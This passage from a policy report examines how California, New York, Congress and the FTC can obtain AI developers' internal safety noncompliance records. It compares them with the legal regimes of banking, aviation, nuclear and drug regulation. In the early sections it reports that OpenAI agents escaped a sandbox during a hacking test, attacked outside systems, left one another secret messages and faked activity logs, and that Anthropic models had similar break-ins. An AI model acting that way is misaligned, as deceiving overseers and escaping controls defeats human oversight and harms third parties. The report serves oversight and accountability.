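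### Why the Hugging Face break-in fell outside the duty

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The table compares them with what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026:

| Kind of incident | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury | No reported theft of weights, and no injuries |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | The agents carried out a cyberattack, but the damage was nowhere near 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion |
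| A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour | The agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs during a test of hacking ability |

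The first three kinds clearly don't apply. The fourth comes closer to applying than much of the coverage suggested, because it requires no actual harm and excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, so a prosecutor could argue that the test was not meant to elicit faked logs. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, by contrast, reported that SB 53 covers only deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

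The prosecutor would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could reasonably argue that it did not, because the agents were trying to get the answers to a test and accessed only five customer datasets. The opposite view is also reasonable, since about 700 agents joined the attack and nobody at OpenAI stopped them.

State officials sided with OpenAI. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. OpenAI didn't publish its technical report until 26 August, and the independent investigation by METR and Redwood Research, which described the secret messages and the faked logs, also came out in late August. Unless OES had private information, it reached its view before seeing the evidence most relevant to the fourth kind of incident.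 OES later told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believed his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in if the governor had signed it. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor".

After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's authors has since joined OES, so the office is probably familiar with the argument.

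With a lower threshold, the state would receive reports of more incidents, but most deviations never cause an incident. To learn about those deviations, the state would have to separately require developers to report noncompliance, for example in an annual list of non-adherence like the one that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must compile.

### What OES and the attorney general can demand

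OES has little power to follow up on incident reports. SB 53 does not authorise it to demand documents, question staff or inspect a developer's systems. If a report left out when managers first learned of the incident, OES could ask the developer for the date and, if the developer refused, refer the matter to the attorney general.

Only California's attorney general can sue for fines under SB 53. Each fine depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. The attorney general can also use subpoenas to investigate under the state's general laws, without waiting for an incident report or a complaint, and can ask a court to order a company to comply if it refuses.

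Records of a safety deviation may no longer exist by the time it is discovered. SB 53 requires developers to keep any information they redact from documents the law makes them publish for five years. It has no similar rule for internal complaints, approved exceptions or the minutes of safety meetings. Companies must generally preserve evidence once they expect a lawsuit, but they might not expect one until years after the records were routinely deleted.

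### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public test of SB 53 concerned an alleged broken promise rather than an incident. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

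OpenAI answered that the safeguards were needed only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report it released with GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said the model had not shown long-range autonomy. OpenAI had no definitive test for this, so it relied on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

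The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an ambiguous rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

The public documents can't settle this. They give OpenAI's interpretation and its conclusion, but an enforcer would want to know how the company arrived at them:

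- **Which rules applied.** OpenAI did not publish its separate framework for SB 53 until May. An enforcer would need to establish that the Preparedness Framework was the legally binding document in February.
- **How staff read the rule before the release.** Drafts, training materials and earlier decisions might show that they had always required both high cyber risk and long-range autonomy. If the second condition first appeared in messages sent a week before the launch, it would look more like an excuse.
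- **What the proxy tests found.** The enforcer would need the original results, the pass marks and the dates when staff set them, because a company could lower a pass mark after seeing a score.
- **What the Safety Advisory Group knew.** Its papers and minutes might contain dissent, a request for more tests or an approved exception.
- **Whether anyone complained.** A staff report could show that someone had raised the same objection internally and how management answered it.

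Most of these are noncompliance records or closely related to them, and the state receives none of them automatically under SB 53. A summary would be a poor substitute because the dispute is partly about whether the company's own account is honest.

OpenAI's good faith might not be a complete defence. SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if it was reasonable and honest, but has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. If a court decided that the rule required the safeguards, an honest misreading could still be a violation, though it would probably deserve a smaller fine.

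The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation at the time, and no case over the release appears to have followed. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

### What a subpoena got from OpenAI

In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of the month he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. He sued the company on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI had handed over public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms.

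OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Bonta's office says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

The state therefore had a count of 80 cases but not the details, so it couldn't tell how many were brief and harmless, whether they were becoming more frequent, or how often staff had noticed and carried on. The complaint gives only the state's side, and a company may have legitimate objections to a broad subpoena. Still, it shows that the legal power to demand records doesn't guarantee that officials will get them within weeks.

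The lawsuit could reveal more, because each side can normally demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, with a judge settling disputes about relevance. This could take years. If OpenAI settles early, the state might never see the raw logs unless it makes access a condition of the settlement.

The complaint's cover lists claims for unfair competition and public nuisance, but none under SB 53. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits misleading business practices, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict control while it failed to follow its own internal policies. Records of deviations from those policies would be strong evidence on that point, and could show what OpenAI's staff knew when the company made those assurances.

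Fines under the Unfair Competition Law are much smaller, at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people misled, which could make the total far larger. Bonta is also asking for court orders to stop the practices, which might matter more to OpenAI than the money.

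One possible reason for not relying on SB 53 is that OpenAI's framework under that law mostly covers released models, and the agents escaped during internal testing. But a framework that neglected the risks of internal use could itself violate SB 53, which requires the framework to describe how the developer manages those risks, including the risk of models getting around oversight.

The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, had access to material from 26 June to 13 July only, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. According to Mission Local, they also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how effective its safeguards were or how well it investigated and fixed the problem. Their report explained a good deal about the agents' behaviour but could not establish whether managers had acted properly on what they knew.

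### New York's RAISE Act

An early draft of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Legislators removed that requirement before they passed the bill in June 2025.

The bill they passed still required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. State officials could ask to see a developer's safety plan with almost no redactions. The bill also counted a critical failure of technical or administrative controls as a safety incident if the failure gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That definition would have made it harder for OpenAI to argue that the July break-in was not reportable.

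California enacted its AI safety law, SB 53, before New York enacted the RAISE Act. In *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, Winshell (2025) writes that SB 53 gave up safety and liability provisions to become law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments replaced most of the text with wording close to California's and removed the duty to keep repeatable test records.

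The final version is still tougher than California's law in some ways. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the June 2025 bill. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers. The department has long supervised banks and insurers, so it has staff who know how to read a company's internal files. They would still need the legal right to see an AI developer's files.

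New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet. Illinois has a similar law. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws in California, New York and Illinois and finds that they centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A separate audit requirement matters because audits can find deviations that caused no incident. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits, and legislators later removed a similar requirement from SB 53.

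### Letters from members of Congress

On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and 21 other House members wrote to Anthropic about the three break-ins by its models during hacking tests. They asked the company to release the logs publicly and answer 17 questions by 24 August (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

In several of the questions, the members were in effect requesting noncompliance records. They asked how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its permitted environment, and how many of those events Anthropic had disclosed to a government body, an affected company or the public. They also asked when the rules required staff to report such events to leaders, and whether staff had followed those rules.

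Anthropic replied on the last day of the deadline. According to Casar (2026), the company disclosed in its reply that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months, and that it had started its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic also described follow-up experiments and said that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented what happened.

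Casar called this insufficient in a second letter on 2 September. He wrote that Anthropic had not released the logs and had not fully answered most of the questions, including the one about how many events there were. He pointed out that without the logs, nobody outside the company could test its assurance about safeguards. He set a new deadline of 15 September.

No later reply to Casar appears to be public. In September, Anthropic answered some of his questions in published material that covered the fourth incident and the results of the follow-up experiments.

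Anthropic had good reason not to publish the raw logs, because they recorded attacks on real organisations and probably contained stolen passwords, personal information and methods that other attackers could copy. It had promised to give METR access to transcripts, which is a safer way to have them checked. But those concerns don't apply to a count of how often models had left their permitted environments, because attackers couldn't do much with that number. OpenAI gave California's investigators a similar figure.

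The members could not compel an answer, because a letter from a member of Congress is only a request. A company can legally ignore it, answer only part of it, or reply with a press release. The letter puts pressure on the company mainly through publicity. Members can also try to use a poor answer to build support for a hearing or a new law.

A subpoena creates a legal duty to provide documents or testify. In the House, committees and subcommittees can issue one, often through their chairs, but individual members can't. All 22 signatories were Democrats, who were then in the minority, so they would have needed Republican help to issue one. Mission Local reported in September that members of Congress had also demanded key records from OpenAI, "to little avail".

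A company that defies a congressional subpoena risks a vote to hold it in contempt. The House can then refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution or ask a court to enforce the subpoena. Either route can take a long time, and the Justice Department may decline to prosecute. The committee issuing the subpoena must have a legitimate legislative purpose, such as deciding whether to require developers to report safety noncompliance, and can't use its powers simply to punish a company.

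Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement in an investigation that a congressional committee has authorised, but it probably does not cover a reply to one member's letter.

Unlike regulators, congressional committees can generally decide for themselves whether to publish raw logs they receive, even if a company considers them trade secrets. Committee staff could reduce the risk of disclosure by reading sensitive files at the company's offices and taking away only what they need.

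### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. At the start of October 2026, Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that the agency was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

Two weeks later the FTC confirmed it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) says the agency reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) also reports Anthropic's warning that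 the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

The FTC can look at noncompliance records without an AI safety law. A company deceives consumers if it makes a claim that is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to them. The agency has long used this rule against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and it could apply the rule to safety frameworks too. If Anthropic told customers that it followed its Responsible Scaling Policy while its files showed repeated breaches, the FTC could argue that the statement was deceptive, even if the policy was voluntary and SB 53 didn't cover it.

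This lets the FTC pursue deviations that California might miss, but the agency has to connect them to consumers. If a company skipped a test of a model that only its staff used and that it never described publicly, the FTC would have a weak deception case.

A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw its demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the agency can ask a federal court to enforce it. Documents the FTC obtains this way are normally exempt from public disclosure, but the agency cannot withhold them from Congress. A congressional committee that asked for the Anthropic files could therefore get them through the FTC, although the agency would have to tell Anthropic about the request.

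The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement under its general law. But it can obtain an order governing the company's future conduct and seek fines if the company breaks it. Such an order could matter more than a fine. In 2019, for example, the FTC required Facebook to let an independent assessor review its privacy programme every two years. The assessor had to do its own sampling and testing and could not rely mainly on what management told it.

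An AI developer under an FTC order like Facebook's would have to show an assessor its original noncompliance records, and the assessor would report to the FTC, which could act on them. This route isn't quick. Facebook's order followed a long investigation and came with a $5 billion penalty for breaking an earlier order. The FTC also has no general requirement that AI developers record deviations. If a company had kept no useful records, an order could only require it to keep them from then on.

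### Bills that would open internal records

Congress could give an agency a standing right of access, but it had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026. Duball reports that companies were instead starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework President Trump had laid out.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would give the government the most access to developers' files. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers to provide the information the department needed to run it, such as code, training data, model weights and details of how they trained the model. A company that refused could face fines of at least $1 million a day.

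Those materials would help officials judge how dangerous a model is, but would be less useful for checking whether staff had followed the company's safety rules. The department could perhaps argue that it needed reports of failed or skipped tests to run its programme, but the bill's examples concern the model and its training, not complaints or approved exceptions.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, addresses independent evaluation. Any bill of this kind would need to specify whether evaluators could read governance records as well as test models. An evaluator who could test a model but not read the minutes of the meeting that approved it could find that the model was dangerous without learning that employees had already said so.

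## Whether wider access makes staff record less

The main objection to wider access is that the records will no longer be worth reading once outsiders can get them, which would make subpoenas, audits and reporting laws useless. An engineer who expects a regulator, a court or a newspaper to read an entry may write less, and a lawyer may write more of what remains. An entry that would have read "we skipped the biology test because we were behind schedule" might become "evaluation timing under review with counsel", or the engineer might just mention the problem to a colleague and record nothing.

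Suppose a developer's staff record 200 deviations a year and a regulator sees a summary of 12. The developer then opens the whole log to the regulator, and staff become wary and record only 120. The regulator still sees ten times as many cases as before, and would see fewer only if recording fell by more than 94%. But the safety team, which used to see all 200, no longer learns about 80 that it could have fixed. The objection that wider access discourages recording is therefore strongest as a warning about what the company itself will stop learning.

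Companies sometimes train staff to write less. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. He described how the company had taught employees to avoid words that might interest antitrust authorities, let many internal chats auto-delete after 24 hours, and told staff to add in-house lawyers to emails about certain contracts. Those messages concerned business deals, but Google is also a leading AI developer, and its employees might carry these habits into safety records.

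### Four fears and the protections that answer them

People hold back for different reasons, and a protection that answers one fear may do nothing for another:

| Fear | Who has it | Protection | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | The person who made the mistake, and the company | Immunity for prompt and honest reports | Someone outside the agreement can still sue |
| Lawsuits | The company and its lawyers | A law that keeps a file privileged after a regulator reads it | Opponents can still ask witnesses about the facts |
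| Leaks of security details or trade secrets | The company | Redaction, controlled reading rooms and penalties for officials who leak | Fewer people can check the reader's conclusions |
| Being identified | The person who reports | Confidential handling and the removal of names | Details that only a few people know can reveal the author |

An engineer who accidentally switches off a biological-weapons filter gains little from anonymity, because the system's history shows who changed the setting. That engineer needs a promise of leniency. A colleague who notices and reports the change has done nothing wrong and needs anonymity instead. SB 53's anonymous channel is meant for the colleague, while the AI Act's confidentiality rules mostly protect the company's secrets.

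### What legal privilege covers

US courts protect confidential communications between a company and its lawyers if they are made to get or give legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied this attorney-client privilege to what ordinary employees tell company lawyers during an internal investigation. A separate rule, the work-product doctrine, protects material prepared by lawyers, or by people helping them, because they expect a lawsuit.

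Neither rule protects the underlying facts from disclosure. If an engineer tells a lawyer that the team skipped a test, the other side in a lawsuit can still ask the engineer whether the team skipped it. A log entry the engineer wrote as part of normal work isn't privileged, and copying in a lawyer doesn't normally change that. In an investigation file, the lawyer's interview notes and memo would probably be privileged, but the server data and test results would not.

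A company that fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to put lawyers in charge early and to ask staff to explain themselves to a lawyer before writing anything down. The only frank account of why the team skipped the test may then be in a privileged memo. Sharing the memo widely could end the privilege, so the engineers who have to fix the release system may never read it.

Sharing such a memo with even one agency can end its protection against everyone else. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (2012) describes the *Pacific Pictures* case, which arose from a dispute between DC Comics and the heirs of Superman's creators. DC Comics' opponents had given privileged documents to the government under a grand jury subpoena, and DC Comics then asked for them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers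 California, treated the handover as voluntary and held that the privilege no longer applied against any third party. The court reasoned that privilege exists to encourage clients to be open with their lawyers, and that letting clients share documents selectively doesn't serve that purpose. Most courts that have considered the question agree, according to K&L Gates.

If an AI developer's lawyers interviewed 15 employees about a skipped test and gave California's attorney general their memo on the interviews as a sign of good faith, a shareholder who later sued could probably demand the memo too. A cautious developer would therefore give the state only a chronology of events.

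A developer that shares privileged files may lose the privilege even if it had already committed to sharing them. Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* describes a case in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that it had been obliged to give privileged material to a Defense Department audit agency. An appeals court held that the disclosure was voluntary, even if the university had made that choice when it became a defence contractor. A court might reach the same conclusion about a developer that signed a contract giving an outside evaluator full access.

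Work-product protection is harder to lose. In *United States v. Deloitte* (2010), another appeals court let Dow Chemical keep this protection for material it had shown its auditor, because the auditor was not a likely opponent in court. A developer could cite that case if it had shown work product to METR, but would have trouble doing so if it had shown the material to an attorney general.

### How banks can share privileged files with examiners

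Under section 1828(x) of title 12 of the US Code, Congress lets a bank give information to a banking supervisor as part of supervision and still claim any privilege it has against others. Section 1821(t) lets the agencies share the information with one another without waiving that privilege. Lathrop GPM's *Protection for Privileged Information Disclosed to CFPB Clarified* explains that these rules are meant to spare banks a choice between informing their regulators and keeping their privilege.

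This protection depends on the law naming the right agencies. When Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, it did not add the bureau to section 1828(x). According to Mondaq's *CFPB Treatment of Privileged Information*, the bureau insisted it had the same authority as the older supervisors. But banks could not be sure a court would agree until Congress added the bureau by name in 2012. SB 53 has no such clause for files an AI developer gives to California.

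Bank examiners can read almost all of a bank's records. They can also interview its in-house lawyers in full and examine the lawyers' records, according to JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*. Their power to demand privileged documents is disputed, and NYU's *Banking Regulators’ Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues that they don't have it. Section 1828(x) makes that dispute less important, because it leaves a bank with less to lose by handing the documents over.

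Examiners must also keep what they learn confidential. *18 USC 1906* (OpenJurist) forbids them to tell outsiders the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for its loans. The bank generally may not publish the examiners' findings without permission.

This secrecy protects candour, but it also hides whether the regulator acts on what it reads. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. The public learned this only when the Federal Reserve released the records after the collapse, so depositors and investors couldn't ask earlier why supervisors had let so many problems accumulate.

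### Aviation's protection for people who report

Bank secrecy mainly reassures the company, whereas aviation's reporting schemes are designed to reassure the person who made the mistake. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started one in 1975 and promised not to use reports against the people who sent them. Pilots and controllers didn't trust it, because the FAA could also fine them or suspend their licences. A year later, the FAA asked NASA, which had no power to punish anyone, to run the scheme instead.

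Reynard's *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* describes how NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) processes reports. A lawyer reads each report and forwards any that describe a crime or an accident to the authorities, with the reporter's name attached. Analysts handle the rest. They may phone the reporter for more detail, then delete the names of people and companies and any aircraft numbers. They return the strip of the form that carried the name to the reporter as proof of filing.

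The reporter gets two kinds of immunity. "Use immunity" means the FAA can't use the report, or anything learned from it, to punish someone. "Transactional immunity" means that if the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it may still record a violation but will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence. This protection applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and the reporter filed within ten days and had a clean record for the previous five years. Reynard thinks such a scheme could perhaps succeed without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity.

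Airlines also run Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs), in which the regulator, the FAA, reads employees' safety reports. A committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union decides by consensus how to respond to each report. If the committee accepts a report, the FAA doesn't fine the employee or suspend their licence, and the airline doesn't discipline them for what they reported. Reports involving deliberate falsification, crimes, or drug or alcohol use don't qualify.

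A separate set of rules, Part 193 of the federal aviation regulations, keeps voluntary reports from the public. The FAA can protect a category of information if it finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing such information. It then withholds the protected information when responding to public records requests. The FAA can still publish findings that don't identify anyone, and it can disclose protected information when safety or security requires it.

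### Nuclear inspectors and the industry's private reviews

Staff can keep recording problems even when a regulator reads the raw log, as they do at US nuclear plants. Federal rules require a plant to find and correct conditions that could affect safety, and staff enter problems large and small in a corrective action programme. A plant can generate thousands of entries a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at each plant. They routinely look through new entries, follow up some of them and search for trends.

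The NRC's enforcement policy gives plants a reason to record problems. If a violation is minor and the plant has restored compliance and entered the problem in its programme, the NRC normally documents it without a formal citation. A plant that leaves the entry out can lose this leniency. The high volume of entries is evidence against the idea that access always makes staff stop recording problems, but it doesn't prove that staff are candid, since the law requires plants to keep these records.

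The industry's own reviews are more secret. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends experienced staff from other plants to assess each plant. INPO shares its criticisms with the plant and its executives but does not publish them. NRC staff can read INPO's plant evaluations but ordinarily don't take copies.

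INPO gave the NRC copies of some reports on safety events on condition that the agency keep them confidential. A campaign group sued to obtain them. In 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold the reports because INPO had provided them voluntarily and did not customarily release such information to the public.

Two sets of readers can still miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The plant's staff had been recording acid deposits for years, and the records were candid enough, but their readers, including NRC inspectors, hadn't recognised what the deposits meant.

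### Drug and device makers' failures and self-criticism

If a batch of medicine fails a test or a worker departs from a written procedure, the manufacturer must investigate, and Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors can read the record of the investigation. But under a policy that the FDA (2007) restated, inspectors on routine visits don't read reports of a company's audits of its own quality programme. The policy aims to encourage audits that are "candid and meaningful".

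The FDA can instead ask the company to certify in writing that it carried out the audits and made any necessary corrections. It can still obtain audit reports in lawsuits, under search warrants and in some inspections prompted by a specific concern.

A company can't keep a problem from inspectors just because its own audit found it. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements*, a drug maker may discard a routine audit report after checking that it has made every correction, but it must keep the records of those corrections. Suppose an auditor writes that a production team is careless and that one mixing step is too short. Inspectors may never read the remark about the team, but they can see that the company lengthened the step and how it investigated the effect on earlier batches.

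The FDA has abandoned this division for medical devices. Since 2 February 2026, its inspectors have been able to read device makers' internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews. The FDA's reason, given in its *Quality Management System Regulation*, is that the companies already have to provide these documents to other regulators, so showing them to the FDA adds no burden. This reason doesn't address the worry about candour. Most comments on this point had asked the FDA to keep the exemption, according to a passage of the final rule quoted in LeBlanc's *FDA inspections* (2024).

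An FDA official has since said that inspectors need a reason to open these files, such as finding violations in how a company manages risk. But a lawyer who advises device makers called the new access a "huge change", according to RAPS's *FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections*. Researchers could eventually compare device makers' audits from before and after February with audits from drug makers, which still have the old protection. If device makers' audits became shorter and vaguer while drug makers' did not, that would be better support for the objection than most existing evidence.

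### Evidence from environmental audits

Hester (2022) notes that no comprehensive data show whether privileges for self-examination promote good behaviour or hinder regulators. The largest body of research concerns US environmental law. By the late 1990s, more than 20 states had passed laws that kept companies' environmental audits secret, waived penalties for violations that companies found and disclosed, or did both. Other states had milder audit policies, and some had neither such a law nor a policy.

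The National Conference of State Legislatures surveyed environmental managers at 988 factories to see whether the laws had made a difference. Stoner and Miller (1999), in *National Conference of State Legislatures Study Finds That State Environmental Audit Laws*, report the results:

| | States with an audit law | States with an audit policy | States with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories that conducted audits | 78% | 82% | 80% |
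| Auditing factories that had ever disclosed a violation found in an audit | 28% | 29% | 29% |

None of the differences in auditing was statistically significant. If the factories were spread evenly across the three groups, the margin of error for comparing two groups would be about six percentage points. A large effect on auditing is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. Only 41% of the factories the researchers contacted took part, and companies with something to hide may have been less likely to answer.

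Stoner and Miller worked for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which had opposed these laws for ten years and helped pay for the survey but didn't design or run it. Their article also contains evidence against their own position. Among factories that didn't audit, the second most important reason was fear that an agency would obtain the report and use it against them. About 47% of these factories in states with protective laws called this fear very important, compared with 36% in states with only a policy. The groups were small, so the gap may be due to chance, but the laws clearly hadn't removed the fear.

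Companies seem to respond more to the risk of being caught. The EPA's own Audit Policy reduces or waives penalties for companies that promptly disclose and correct violations they find themselves. Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to report themselves under the policy if the agency had recently inspected them, prosecuted them or singled them out for closer attention. This could be partly because inspectors choose facilities with more to disclose, but other researchers have also found more self-reporting where inspections are frequent.

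Two EPA campaigns combined the threat of inspection with lower penalties for companies that reported their own violations. In 1996 the agency wrote to 22 small steel mills that it would inspect such mills the following year, and it offered lower penalties to those that audited themselves first. Twelve disclosed violations and paid no penalty. In Missouri, the agency gave rock-crushing companies three months to report violations, and 45 did so, paying an average of about $20,000 each. The last of the cases against companies that had not reported settled for about $400,000.

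*Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) reports that nearly 3,500 facilities used the EPA's Audit Policy between 1997 and 2003. Those that disclosed violations of the Clean Air Act later faced fewer inspections and improved their compliance records. But many of the disclosures concerned paperwork, and the paper cites earlier research suggesting that companies don't report significant violations because doing so under the policy isn't in their interest. An amnesty can therefore produce many reports of minor violations while significant ones go unreported.

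### Evidence from aviation

Aviation's history gives more support to the objection. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA ran a scheme for reporting near misses between aircraft. After about a year it withdrew the immunity it had offered, and reports fell so sharply that the agency abandoned the scheme. When NASA's system began in 1976, reports rose about tenfold, according to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980). The account comes from congressional testimony by supporters of immunity. NASA's system also changed who received the reports, so immunity may not explain the whole rise.

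Immunity also had drawbacks. The head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, said it had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, when the agency completed 324. He also said that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. A congressman who examined the blocked cases replied that more than a quarter had failed only because the FAA had not checked with NASA in time.

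In 1979 the FAA narrowed the immunity so that a report protected only the person who filed it, not everyone involved in the incident. Reports increased afterwards, although supporters of the old rule had warned that people might stop reporting. NASA's system had been receiving a little more than 5,000 reports a year. By the mid-1990s, according to Reynard, it had received over 297,000 in total, an average of more than 15,000 a year. Growth in air traffic and better publicity probably explain some of the increase. But people kept reporting after they lost some immunity and kept confidentiality, which fits Reynard's view that use immunity matters more. The FAA still offers limited immunity to people who report within ten days.

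Air traffic controllers later got their own non-punitive reporting programme, similar to the airlines' ASAPs. Rosenkrans (2012) writes in *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)* that they then sent in far more reports, which NASA's staff thought were also more candid and detailed. Recorded air traffic errors rose from 1,895 to 4,394 in one year, according to AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses*. The FAA attributed much of the rise to better reporting, including new automated reporting at some facilities.

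Government auditors found that this wasn't the whole explanation, because errors had also increased at centres where computers detected them. Jansen (2013) reports that the FAA's automated detection system recorded a 39% increase in the period that the Transportation Department's inspector general examined. An independent count like this can show how much of a rise in reports comes from more errors and how much from greater willingness to report them. For example, if reports double while a detector that works as well as before finds 39% more errors, the share of errors that people report must have risen by about 44% (2 ÷ 1.39 ≈ 1.44).

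The environmental and aviation findings may conflict less than they seem. The environmental studies concern companies, which decide with their lawyers whether to disclose a violation and can weigh the penalty against the risk of discovery. The aviation schemes ask individuals to describe their own mistakes, often when nobody else would find out. Together they suggest that companies disclose more when they expect an inspection, while individuals disclose more when their reports can't be used to punish them. Stubben and Welch's research on hotlines doesn't settle the question, because it concerns reports that stay inside the company.

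### How well these comparisons fit AI developers

Removing names works in aviation because there are so many pilots and flights. An AI developer's record is much easier to identify because the EU's Code of Practice has only a handful of prominent signatories. If an entry mentioned a new model's hacking evaluation in early July and a message board that agents used, most people in the industry would know which developer it came from. Changing the date and removing the type of test would hide the company better, but those may be the details another developer needs to avoid the same mistake.

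AI developers also lack an agreed scale for grading deviations. The NRC grades the safety significance of its inspection findings by colour, from green to red, so a rule that treats minor violations leniently is reasonably clear. An AI developer that promised to report every "serious" deviation to an agency could decide for itself what was serious. Anthropic graded all four of its 2024 shortfalls as minimal risk, but another company might have graded the missing elicitation techniques more severely.

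Some entries in an AI developer's log would be dangerous to publish. One might include wording that gets past a biological-weapons filter, whereas a pilot's account of a misheard instruction can safely go into a public database. Nuclear plants and banks also have secrets, but the law specifies which officials may see them and how those officials must protect them. Many AI evaluators, by contrast, work under contracts with the companies they examine.

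AI developers have an advantage because software writes a growing share of their records. Wider access should do less harm to these automatic logs than to staff reports, since the software records the same events whether or not the logs might be subpoenaed. However, people still decide what the software monitors and how long the company keeps the results. Lawyers who could no longer influence the wording of an entry might try to shorten the retention period instead. Fixing that period before anyone knows what the logs contain would make this harder.

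### Designs between secrecy and full disclosure

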